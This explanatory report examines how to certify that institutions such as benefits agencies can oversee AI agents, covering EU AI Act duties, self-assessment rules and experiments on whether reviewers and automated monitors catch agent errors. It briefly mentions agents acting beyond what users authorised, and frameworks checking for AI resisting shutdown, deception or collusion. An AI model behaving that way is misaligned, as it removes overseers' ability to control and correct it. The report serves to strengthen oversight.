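# Certifying that an institution is ready to oversee AI agents before it buys or deploys them

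## What is certified, by whom and when

A readiness certificate is a statement that an institution meets set requirements for overseeing AI agents, made before it buys or deploys them. It covers who at the institution will watch the agents, what those people may do, what records they have, and whether the controls work. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and banking already examine organisations before letting them operate, and readiness certification would involve a similar examination of institutions that hand work to AI.

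An imagined public benefits agency wants software to handle claims. The system would read each claim, write to the claimant for missing documents and change the payment record once they arrive. Staff would see some changes before they take effect and others only afterwards. Much of this arrangement already exists. Michigan's health and human services department has an AI tool that reviews food-benefit payments before they go out, and its chief operating officer told state senators in March that it had done 17,500 case reads in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). In California, the health plan Kern Family Health Care uses an AI caller named Angelica to get members to renew their public health insurance. It has made more than 800,000 calls since late 2025, KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid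 Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* reports. The imagined system would add the power to change what people are paid.

Agencies have a financial reason to adopt AI quickly. Under a new US law, states that make too many payment errors in SNAP, the food-benefit programme, must pay part of the cost of benefits. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) reports that Florida's error rate of 12.97% could cost the state $1 billion, and that its budget gave officials until 1 September 2026 to find an AI vendor. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* gives a national error rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, so Florida is not unusual.

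An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software, without a person approving every step. Many AI systems in benefits offices fall outside that definition. The SNAP Policy Navigator, which Code for America (2026) is developing with the AI company Anthropic, answers caseworkers' questions about the rules, but the caseworkers handle the cases themselves. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks benefit claims for review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department's assurance that staff will always make the decisions. The invented agency's system is an agent because it writes to claimants and alters records, sometimes before anyone has checked what it is doing. The agency is the deploying institution, meaning the organisation that uses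 an agent in its own work, whether it bought the agent or built it.

### What a test of the agent leaves open

Suppose the agency runs the agent on a thousand old claims and finds 95% of the payment changes correct. How many wrong payments reach claimants still depends on the office around the agent. Write *e* for the share of the agent's changes that are wrong, *r* for the share of changes that staff review before they take effect, and *c* for the share of errors that reviewers catch in what they review. If staff choose cases for review at random and correct every error they catch, the share of changes that go out wrong is

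*e* × (1 − *r* × *c*).

The test on old claims measures *e*, but not *r* or *c*, which depend on the agency. In a made-up example, an agent errs in 5% of cases, and the office reviews every change and catches 80% of the errors, so errors remain in 1% of cases. A second office has a better agent that errs in only 2% of cases, but it reviews a quarter of the changes and catches half of the errors in them. Errors remain in 1.75% of its cases, so it makes more wrong payments despite having the better agent. The formula also leaves out time. If an update breaks the agent on a Friday evening, the damage grows until somebody notices and someone with the authority to stop the agent does so.

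The DWP has published half of this calculation for another of its tools, which matches the health conditions that claimants enter against a central list. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* reports that 87% of matches are correct, up from 35% for the version in use until 2024. Staff have to catch the other 13%. The department responded to the risk that staff simply accept the tool's answer by saying they had been trained to check it. The training may well help, but the share of wrong matches that trained staff catch would have to be measured separately.

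Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state over it, found "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically" until more than a year and a half into its use, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). This is only one side's account of the dispute. An accuracy test on the algorithm would not have revealed the problem he describes, but a few questions to the staff probably would have.

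An institution may also have too few people to oversee agents. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was speaking of IT and security rather than benefits, and he still wanted agents to have minimal privileges, on networks under continuous monitoring.

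His alternative is a reason for the test to define oversight capacity broadly, as the institution's demonstrated ability to notice, judge, correct and stop what its agents do. Having a person approve each step is one way to get it. Tight permissions and good monitoring may be another, if the institution can show that they work. For the benefits agency, noticing means learning that payments to one group of claimants have dropped. Judging takes someone who knows the benefit rules well enough to see that the drop is a mistake. To correct the mistake, the agency must restore the payments and tell the claimants. To stop the agent, someone must be able to cut off its access to the payment system.

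### The product, the supplier and the institution

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, uses the term "object" for whatever the requirements apply to. Its examples include products, data, persons and organisations. When an institution buys AI, an assessor could examine the product, the supplier, or the institution that will use the product. In Kern Family's case, these are the calling software, the San Francisco startup that sells it (Careforce), and the health plan itself. An assessor of the software would check whether it gives correct renewal dates in Spanish. An assessor of Careforce would ask about data security and how fast the company fixes faults. An assessor of Kern Family would ask how many of the 800,000 calls anybody listens to, and what happens when a member complains.

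Good results for one certified object are weak evidence about another. For example, a careful supplier can sell an accurate product to an office where one tired reviewer covers four counties.

Assessments before a contract mostly cover the supplier and what it sells, because in a tender the buyer questions the sellers. The conditions described in TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims* were of this kind. The DWP sought an AI agent to route benefit calls, under a contract worth up to £23.4 million, and required hosting in the UK on a dedicated cloud and compliance with data-protection law and the government's security framework. The buyer writes the questions and has little reason to set hard ones for itself, and the seller has little reason to raise them because it wants the sale.

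Open Contracting Partnership's *AI readiness in the public sector* advises agencies to look for their own capability gaps before they buy, and to check that somebody has the time and the responsibility to manage the vendor after the award. It also acknowledges that many public bodies buy AI without all of these conditions in place. Amy Gleason, administrator of the US DOGE Service, said in November that government needs employees who understand what contractors are delivering, as reported in MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. A readiness certificate would turn such advice into requirements that an institution could fail to meet. It would assess the institution that receives an AI system rather than the model, as Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) do in *Beyond Model Readiness*.

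### Who does the checking

In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the person or organisation that provides the object being assessed, or is itself that object. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user interest in the object, as the purchaser of a product does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. ISO/IEC warns against confusing these parties with the parties to a contract. The warning is needed here because the agency's role depends on what is being assessed.

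| Object | First-party | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | The vendor tests its own agent | The agency tests the agent before it buys | An independent laboratory tests the agent |
| The vendor | The vendor declares that it meets the requirements | The agency audits the vendor | A certification body audits the vendor |
| The agency | The agency assesses itself and signs the result | The vendor examines the agency before it grants access | An independent body or a public authority examines the agency |

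Two cells in the last row apply the standard's definitions loosely. A vendor's verdict on its customer counts as second-party here because the vendor has a stake in the sale, though "user interest" is a loose fit, since the vendor does not use its customer. The standard includes regulators that protect consumers and the public among its examples of second parties, since they act for users, but here a public authority outside the contract counts as third-party. A federal department that pays for the benefits is harder to classify because it has a financial stake in the result.

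If the agency pays an outside consultant to audit it and controls the work, the audit is still first-party, however good the consultant is.

The name for the resulting statement also depends on which party makes it. A first-party statement is a declaration and a third-party statement is a certification, but the standard has no word for a second-party statement. By these definitions, an agency that signs its own readiness statement has made a declaration, even if the form is titled "certificate". Accreditation is a third-party statement that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. In health care, "accreditation" also refers to the approval of a hospital, which is closer to certification in the standard's terms.

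A certificate records a finding that an organisation meets requirements. It differs from a licence, which is a public authority's permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. An authority can make a certificate a condition of a licence, but without such a rule or a contract clause, the certificate binds nobody. According to the standard, a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee on its own.

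### Four moments for a check

Before the tender, the agency has not chosen an agent, so an assessor can examine only what the agency would bring to any agent: how many people know the benefit rules, who may order a halt, and what records it already keeps of payment changes. A bad result is easy to act on at this stage because the agency can still hire, plan something smaller or wait. But the time may be short. WLRN reports that on 3 August 2026, four weeks before Florida's deadline for finding a vendor, seven members of Congress were still asking the state how it would choose one and what safeguards it would have.

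Between issuing the tender and signing the contract, the agency knows which agents are on offer, can have its own reviewers work with a candidate in a test environment, and can still decide not to buy. The DWP's timetable for its call-routing agent left four months between the deadline for companies to request participation, 2 February 2026, and the expected choice of a winner by 1 June. The project was due to begin five weeks after that. An examination of the department's readiness would have fitted far more easily into the four months than into the five weeks.

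A check just before go-live is the most realistic one that puts no claimant at risk, because the accounts, permissions and staff rota already exist at that point. But the agency has also spent money by then and may have moved staff to other work, so a refusal is disruptive. The US food benefits program, SNAP, has had a federal check near this point. *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), from APHSA, the association of state human-services agencies, describes federal guidance from early 2024 that required states to get approval for any use of AI, as a waiver of the rules or a demonstration project. The request had to cover the effect on the civil servants who handle cases, and the state's plans for monitoring and auditing. In a later memo, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service (2025) encouraged states to automate within the legal framework. States must notify the Service of major changes, including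 substantially greater reliance on automated systems for work that such civil servants used to do. A description of planned monitoring is useful to a federal reviewer, but the reviewer cannot tell from it whether the monitoring will catch anything.

Evidence from real work becomes available only after deployment. MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief* reports that Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, says agents can do unexpected things and agencies must keep sampling the agents' work in production. Amanda Renteria, who heads Code for America, told Axios that states should start in small counties and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Assessors also make repeat visits, which they call surveillance, and the body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it based on the findings.

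Leaving everything to this stage harms claimants. Between 2013 and 2015 an automated system in Michigan, MiDAS, sent tens of thousands of residents notices that they had wrongly taken unemployment benefits. Michigan Public reports that the state did not finalise a $20 million settlement over 3,000 false accusations of fraud until 2024, and that more than 1,000 people had declared bankruptcy. Questions about the state's new food-benefit tool have also come late. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil-liberties group, learned of the tool from the testimony in March, when it was already in use, and in July asked for evidence that it works properly.

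### Requirement, evidence, assessor, decision

At any of these moments a certificate has four parts, and a scheme can fail at any of them. One is the requirement, which ISO/IEC defines as a "need or expectation that is stated", and it may be general or detailed. Almost any agency could claim to meet a general requirement such as "Maintain appropriate human oversight". A requirement that "A benefits officer with authority to reverse the change looks at every reduction in payment before it takes effect" is detailed enough for an agency to fail. To write it, somebody has to decide that reductions need more care than increases, and defend that choice.

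Evidence can be a document, an interview, an inspection or a test. The standard distinguishes verification, which confirms claims about things that have already happened, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Readiness schemes can easily confuse the two. An assessor can verify an agency's report that its reviewers caught 41 of 50 planted errors last month. But if the agency promises to review every reduction once the agent is live, the assessor can at most find the promise plausible, by comparing the expected number of reductions with the number of reviewers and the minutes each review takes. A certificate issued before deployment always relies partly on validation, so it matters how much of the rest has been verified.

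The assessor needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad answer and enough independence to report it. The vendor knows the agent best but may not be independent enough, because it has the most to lose if certification is refused.

The certification decision is only about whether the institution has demonstrated that it meets the requirements. Whether to buy or switch on the agent is a separate choice, which may belong to the agency, its funder or a regulator. Approval can be conditional, with limits on the agent's scope or period of use while the institution closes named gaps. For example, the benefits agency might let its agent read claims and request documents while the agency recruits the reviewers it lacks, but withhold access to the payment records until those reviewers have started work.

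## What AI rules already require of deploying institutions, and who checks

AI rules already require, or soon will require, some of what a readiness certificate would cover. Under the European Union's AI Act, institutions that use certain AI systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, and public bodies will have to describe that oversight in writing before they start using the systems. But institutions usually judge their own compliance, and few rules require an outside review before a system goes live.

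### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which develops it and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI systems in products covered by those laws can also count as high-risk.

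Institutions must first work out whether they are using a high-risk system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or routes insurance claims. According to the article, most teams have opinions about how to classify their systems, but few have a written policy or an approved decision. An institution that wrongly decides its system is not high-risk may never look at the duties below.

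| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Outside look before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every provider and deployer | Support the AI literacy of staff | None |
| 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent people with authority | None |
| 27 | Public bodies and some private ones | Assess the effect on fundamental rights | A regulator receives the results |
| 43 | Providers of high-risk systems | Show that the system meets the Act's requirements | An outside assessor, for some systems |

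The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended three of these Articles and left Article 26 unchanged. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk duties the most consequential amendment. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

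Some institutions will have longer to comply. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the duties begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly. If the imagined benefits agency were in the EU, and its agent counted as high-risk and went live in November 2027, the agency could run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply, unless the design changed significantly. A vendor's switch to a new underlying model might count as such a change, but the agency would have an interest in arguing that it did not.

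### Competent overseers

Article 26(2) comes closest to requiring oversight capacity. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A benefits officer who notices that a benefit was wrongly reduced but cannot reverse the decision would lack the authority, and an officer who has the authority but handles four hundred cases a day would arguably lack the support.

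The paragraph does not specify how much competence is necessary or how to prove it. IAPP reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The chart shows who holds the job, but somebody would have to test that person to learn whether they can recognise a wrong benefit calculation. Guidelines may narrow this gap. The amended Act now requires the Commission to issue them on Article 26 and to pay particular attention to local public authorities, among others.

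Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, so the quality of oversight depends partly on those instructions. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.26*, a compliance vendor's summary, lists further duties: monitoring the system, telling the provider about risks and incidents, and keeping automatically generated logs for at least six months. Good logs would help an assessor who visits after half a year, but on the first day there are none from live work, so an assessor would need records from a trial.

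### An assessment before first use

The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it. According to the Commission's *Recital 96*, this duty covers public bodies, private bodies that provide public services such as education or housing, and certain other deployers such as banks and insurers. It does not cover a private manufacturer that uses AI to rank job applicants, although Article 26 would still apply to that manufacturer.

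The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint handling. In the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, the deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, of the results. It does not need the regulator's approval to begin.

A regulator that did read the form closely would still learn little about capacity. Suppose the benefits agency writes that an officer will review every reduction in payment, has three officers to do this, and expects 900 reductions a week. Each officer would get 300 cases, or seven and a half minutes per case in a 37.5-hour week with no other work. The agency may be sincere, but the regulator cannot judge whether its promise is plausible without knowing how many officers it has and how many reductions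 it expects.

Article 27 applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the assessment when something it covers changes. In similar cases, deployers may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. But a provider's assessment is a poor source on oversight because the provider does not know who will be on duty in the agency's office.

The 2026 amendments make the exercise easier. A deployer may now refer to, or copy from, its data-protection impact assessment. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, must produce a questionnaire template, including through an automated tool, to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner". A common questionnaire would make institutions easier to compare, but the answers about oversight would still be each institution's own account of its plans.

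### A weaker duty on staff training

Since February 2025, Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to every provider and deployer, whether or not the system is high-risk. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendment, they must only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what staff already know and where they will use the system. Under the new text, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

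The European Parliament and Council say in the preamble that they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Those reasons are sound, since the rule covers a bakery that uses a chatbot as well as a ministry. But an institution can now satisfy Article 4 with a training course that teaches its participants very little, so compliance is weak evidence of readiness.

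The softer wording of the literacy duty does not change Article 26(2). Once the high-risk duties apply, in December 2027 at the earliest, a benefits office will need competent overseers, no matter how little its other staff know about AI. Until then, it only has to support AI literacy.

### Conformity assessment is about the product

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires providers to put high-risk systems through a conformity assessment, and an outside body examines some of these systems before they reach the market. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) lists the requirements that a high-risk system must meet: risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For human oversight, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 43 does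 not require anyone to check whether the buyer has people who can do so.

The outside assessors are called notified bodies. For AI in a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, the manufacturer follows that law's procedure. Some of these laws let manufacturers apply official technical standards instead of using an outside assessor. Manufacturers keep that option if they also apply standards covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The only Annex III uses in the amended Act's list of specialisms for notified bodies are biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition, so the provider of a benefits agent would assess its own product.

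The same list has a technology code for emerging kinds of AI, "including Agentic AI", so a notified body could specialise in agents. Where the law requires an outside assessor, that body could examine an agent and its provider's quality management, but the assessment would not cover the institution deploying the agent.

Autischer and colleagues tested self-certification on a small scale. They rebuilt a facial emotion recognition model from an interactive film installation, in which the story changes with the viewer's expression, and assessed it using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. In the first round, they found that their data included too little information about race and age to judge fairness. Technical testing then revealed reliability problems that a document review could have missed. After they improved the model, it met the criteria they had examined.

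Honest self-assessment led to a better system here. However, the researchers covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness, and openly say they left out others with the same risk rating for lack of time. An institution that needed a certificate to win a contract or keep a budget could do the same without disclosing it. The researchers also conclude that the catalogue cannot replace the official European standards, which were still incomplete.

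An institution may also become a provider without meaning to, because under Article 25 a deployer that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. This could easily happen if an agency connects a general-purpose agent to its payment system and has it decide on benefits. The amended Article obliges the original provider to help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider has no such obligation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An agency that ignored such a clause would have to assess the agent without the original provider's help.

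### Duties on contractors in the United States

The main AI rules for US federal agencies are in two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. M-25-21 covers using AI and includes minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, while M-25-22 covers buying it. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has also proposed a contract clause on AI that would apply to suppliers.

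Nextgov's *Why access to AI does not equal federal mission capability*, a commentary by the consultant Jesse Lambert, describes a contract clause that would require contractors to disclose the AI systems they use within 30 days after the award. Contractors would also have to give notice of material changes to the system, and the clause includes requirements on human oversight and traceability. An agency would thus learn some of what it needs for oversight only after choosing its supplier, too late to help it decide whether it is ready to buy.

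Lambert argues that contract terms cannot create capability in an agency. He wants leaders to ask who owns oversight and escalation once a pilot ends, and whether the agency could move away from the tool without rebuilding everything. He also cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which 44% of federal leaders named the skills gap as the main barrier to modernisation. That figure needs some caution, because he and EY both work in consulting, an industry that sells help with such gaps. An assessor could still use his questions almost unchanged.

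The 2024 federal guidance on SNAP went further than the proposed clause because it required a funder outside the state to approve the deploying institution's plans beforehand, though only on paper.

### Checklists and toolkits for public agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a "readiness" checklist for government agencies, *Appendix 1*, with 62 questions in five stages, from before a proof of concept to after full deployment. Before the proof of concept, an agency considers 22 questions, including whether AI is the right solution, whether the data are good enough, and whether "a governance framework" for oversight and accountability is in place. It should also have approval from its Accountable Official and Chief AI Officer. The checklist names no outside checker.

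Starting this early is sensible, but almost any agency could answer yes to the questions about oversight. None of the 62 questions is about how many errors reviewers catch, who may halt the system, or how long a halt would take. The closest is a pilot-stage question about whether the agency has tried out its processes for support, monitoring and updates. An agency could complete the checklist in good faith without discovering that its weekend staff don't know how to switch the agent off.

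*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that New South Wales requires its state agencies to use its 2026 AI Assessment Framework. Agencies must consider whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception or collusion. These checks concern the system, but an agency would also need someone with the authority and access to shut it down.

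The UK's 2026 risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI tells teams to address risks by keeping auditable logs and using testers independent of the project. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) object in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the toolkit does not specify how independent the testers must be or how much a log proves.

Their own scale shows why this matters. They grade an auditor's independence in four steps:

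- the team reviews its own work;
- a second team in the same reporting line reviews it;
- a separate organisation does so, but the organisation under review pays it;
- somebody else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access.

Colleagues who work nearby and report to the same director are independent of the project team but reach only the second step. They may still find many problems, because they know the work and see it every day. But sharing a director makes it difficult when they find a serious problem a week before a launch that the director has promised to a minister.

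Other governments tie their checks to purchasing or make them voluntary. Japan's 2026 guideline on generative AI in government uses procurement check sheets, with a verification step before release and another after a major model update. Schwab and colleagues note that the guideline binds only those who sell to the government. Singapore has published detailed testing methods, including a toolkit called AI Verify and a 2026 starter kit for applications built on language models, but no one has to use them. A bank or a ministry could use these methods to prepare for an assessment, but an assessor could not object if it chose not to.

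### How common self-assessment is

Schwab and colleagues counted how often rules of this kind leave the checking to the organisation itself. They chose twenty jurisdictions that do not host a developer of the most advanced models, which excluded the United States and China but included the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They included binding laws, guidance, national strategies and bills, and read the original texts instead of summaries.

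An instrument qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such systems. The researchers extracted the relevant provisions, with AI help for much of the material, and normally made one record for each section of an instrument. They counted a provision under "evaluation and verification" only if it required an identified actor to measure or check something and specified what, so they excluded rules that required an annual audit without specifying what the auditor examines. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

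The 136 provisions on evaluation and verification examined here come from sixteen jurisdictions. Ninety (66%) provide for self-assessment, and thirty (22%) allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some provisions let a company either test its own system or hire an independent tester.

Because of the overlap, thirty is too high a figure for the rules that insist on an outsider. If *k* provisions offer the choice, only 30 − *k* provide for a third party without also allowing self-assessment. The number in neither group is

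136 − (90 + 30 − *k*) = 16 + *k*.

This remainder is unsurprising because 23 of the 136 provisions set up institutions or programmes, such as safety institutes and testing toolkits, without requiring anyone to undergo an evaluation.

The counts are also a poor guide to legal force. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and a bill that may never pass counts as much as a statute. The working paper is a draft, and it contradicts itself on Taiwan, which has evaluation rules in the table of findings but none in the text. It covers rules about general-purpose AI rather than the oversight of agents specifically, and most of the checks concern a model or a system. Still, 43 of the provisions apply to deployers and 40 to providers, and the researchers found that self-checking was the default for both.

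One of the six binding provisions, a 2025 resolution by Brazil's National Council of Justice, concerns institutions that use AI. It requires courts to have their AI impact assessments audited. This goes further than Article 27 of the EU AI Act, under which the regulator merely receives the results, but it covers only the judiciary.

Rules that call for outside assessors mostly adapt arrangements from older regulation. The United Arab Emirates' central bank tells the institutions it licenses to have qualified external parties review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, which is ordinary supplier management applied to AI. Dubai's international financial centre has based its certification framework on a data-protection commissioner's existing powers. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, following the model of financial supervision.

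Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot make a company change them.

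## Testing whether reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

When Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act starts to require competent overseers, the easiest evidence for an institution to produce will be a list of named reviewers and a record of their training. Like an organisational chart, these documents do not show what a reviewer does with a wrong decision, so they do not help to estimate *c*, the share of errors caught in reviewed cases.

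Legara and colleagues list qualified reviewers, clear authority to override and continuity of staff among the signs of oversight capacity. They also describe a failure of oversight in which human review "becomes nominal". An office could have everything on their list while its reviewers approve whatever the agent proposes.

### Green's case for proof before adoption

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills, and compared what they require of people with research on what people can do. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output, but does not remove it, even when people have explicit instructions to verify the output. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more when it is wrong. When people override an algorithm,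 they tend to make the result worse.

Catching an algorithm's mistakes is hard partly because governments adopt the algorithm for outperforming their staff at some task, then ask the same staff to check it. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

He also thinks that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a poor tool look safe and shifts blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. A benefits agency could use a list of named reviewers to shift blame in the same way after a scandal.

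Green would presume that human oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does. Developers would first run a quick, inexpensive laboratory study of how laypeople use the algorithm, then repeat it with practitioners. The agency would add a plan for monitoring its reviewers after launch, publish its justification, and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

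Most of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where nobody knows the right answer at the time of the decision. Benefit amounts mostly follow from rules, so a reviewer with the file and enough time can work out the correct one. Benefits officers may therefore do better than the people in Green's studies, but their performance still needs to be measured. Green sets no pass mark, and he points out that good oversight cannot justify a tool that is unjust even when it is accurate.

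While the EU was still drafting the AI Act, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for the conformity assessment to include randomised trials of human oversight. Because that assessment covers the provider's product, such a trial would probably have shown that some people could oversee the system, but not whether a particular buyer's staff could.

### Experiments on people who supervise AI

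*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between applicants for a job or a loan in twelve pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. About a third chose without help, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

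In a study reported by EU Policy Lab (2025), participants followed a generic AI as readily as a fair one, even though they had been told that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants without AI favoured women, but those with the generic AI favoured men. EU Policy Lab concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

These participants often disagreed with the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An assessor who looked only at how often they disagreed would have concluded that they were using their own judgement, but the bias still affected their decisions. It was also hard to spot in any one case because no single recommendation was plainly wrong. Finding it would have required comparing results for men and women across many decisions.

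A tester could plant a bias of this kind. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers simulated an AI's hiring advice so that they could control how biased it was. Participants picked three of five candidates in each of four trials, one without advice and the others with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. A benefits agency could add biased recommendations to a batch of old claims and see whether reviewers notice that one group is losing money.

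Agents make oversight harder because they hand over finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made an automatic check fail, or had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect.

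This was a small study of programming, but it casts doubt on two kinds of evidence an institution might offer, the reviewers' own confidence and activity logs. A log may show that an officer opened a claim, scrolled through it and spent four minutes on it, but the officer could still have missed the mistake.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates could reflect careless review, but a careful reviewer would also approve most requests because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

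Anthropic tested what users miss by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have caught 943.

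Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of mistakes, so real users could catch twice as many and still miss most of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people engage more with occasional large decisions than with frequent small ones, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is wrong.

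An institution that relies on an automated check would need to test that check too. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A benefits office would have to test its own reviewers on its own kind of work, because it can't predict their performance from any of these percentages. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial tasks and proxy measures, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

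### Whether the reviewers have enough time

Reviewers cannot catch mistakes in cases they never reach. Suppose the benefits agency expects its agent to take 6,000 actions a day and sends 10% of them to review. At four minutes each, those 600 cases take 40 hours to review. The agency's six reviewers have five productive hours each, so together they have 30 hours a day, enough for 450 cases. The backlog grows by 150 cases a day and reaches 3,000 after 20 working days. If one reviewer is ill, it grows by 225 a day.

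The hours needed each day are

actions × share reviewed × minutes per case ÷ 60.

The table shows what happens with six reviewers when the agency changes the share or the time.

| Share reviewed | Minutes per case | Cases a day | Hours needed | Daily growth in backlog | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 600 | 40 | 150 | 8 |
| 7.5% | 4 | 450 | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| 10% | 3 | 600 | 30 | 0 | 6 |
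| 10% | 6 | 600 | 60 | 300 | 12 |
| 20% | 4 | 1,200 | 80 | 750 | 16 |
| 5% | 6 | 300 | 30 | 0 | 6 |

Without more staff, the agency can clear its queue by reviewing fewer cases or by spending less time on each. The better choice depends on how much the reviewers' catch rate falls when they work faster. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors in the cases they review at four minutes per case. If the agency reviews a random 7.5% of the agent's actions at that speed, it catches 7.5% × 80% = 6% of all the agent's errors. Reviewing 10% at three minutes each takes the same total time, but it catches more errors only if reviewers still catch more than 60% of those in the cases they review. The agency can find out only by testing reviewers at both speeds.

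Either way, about 94% of the errors go uncaught. Even perfect reviewers who check a random 10% of actions leave 90% of the errors in place. An agency that cannot review most actions therefore has to review the ones where a mistake would do the most harm, such as reductions in payment.

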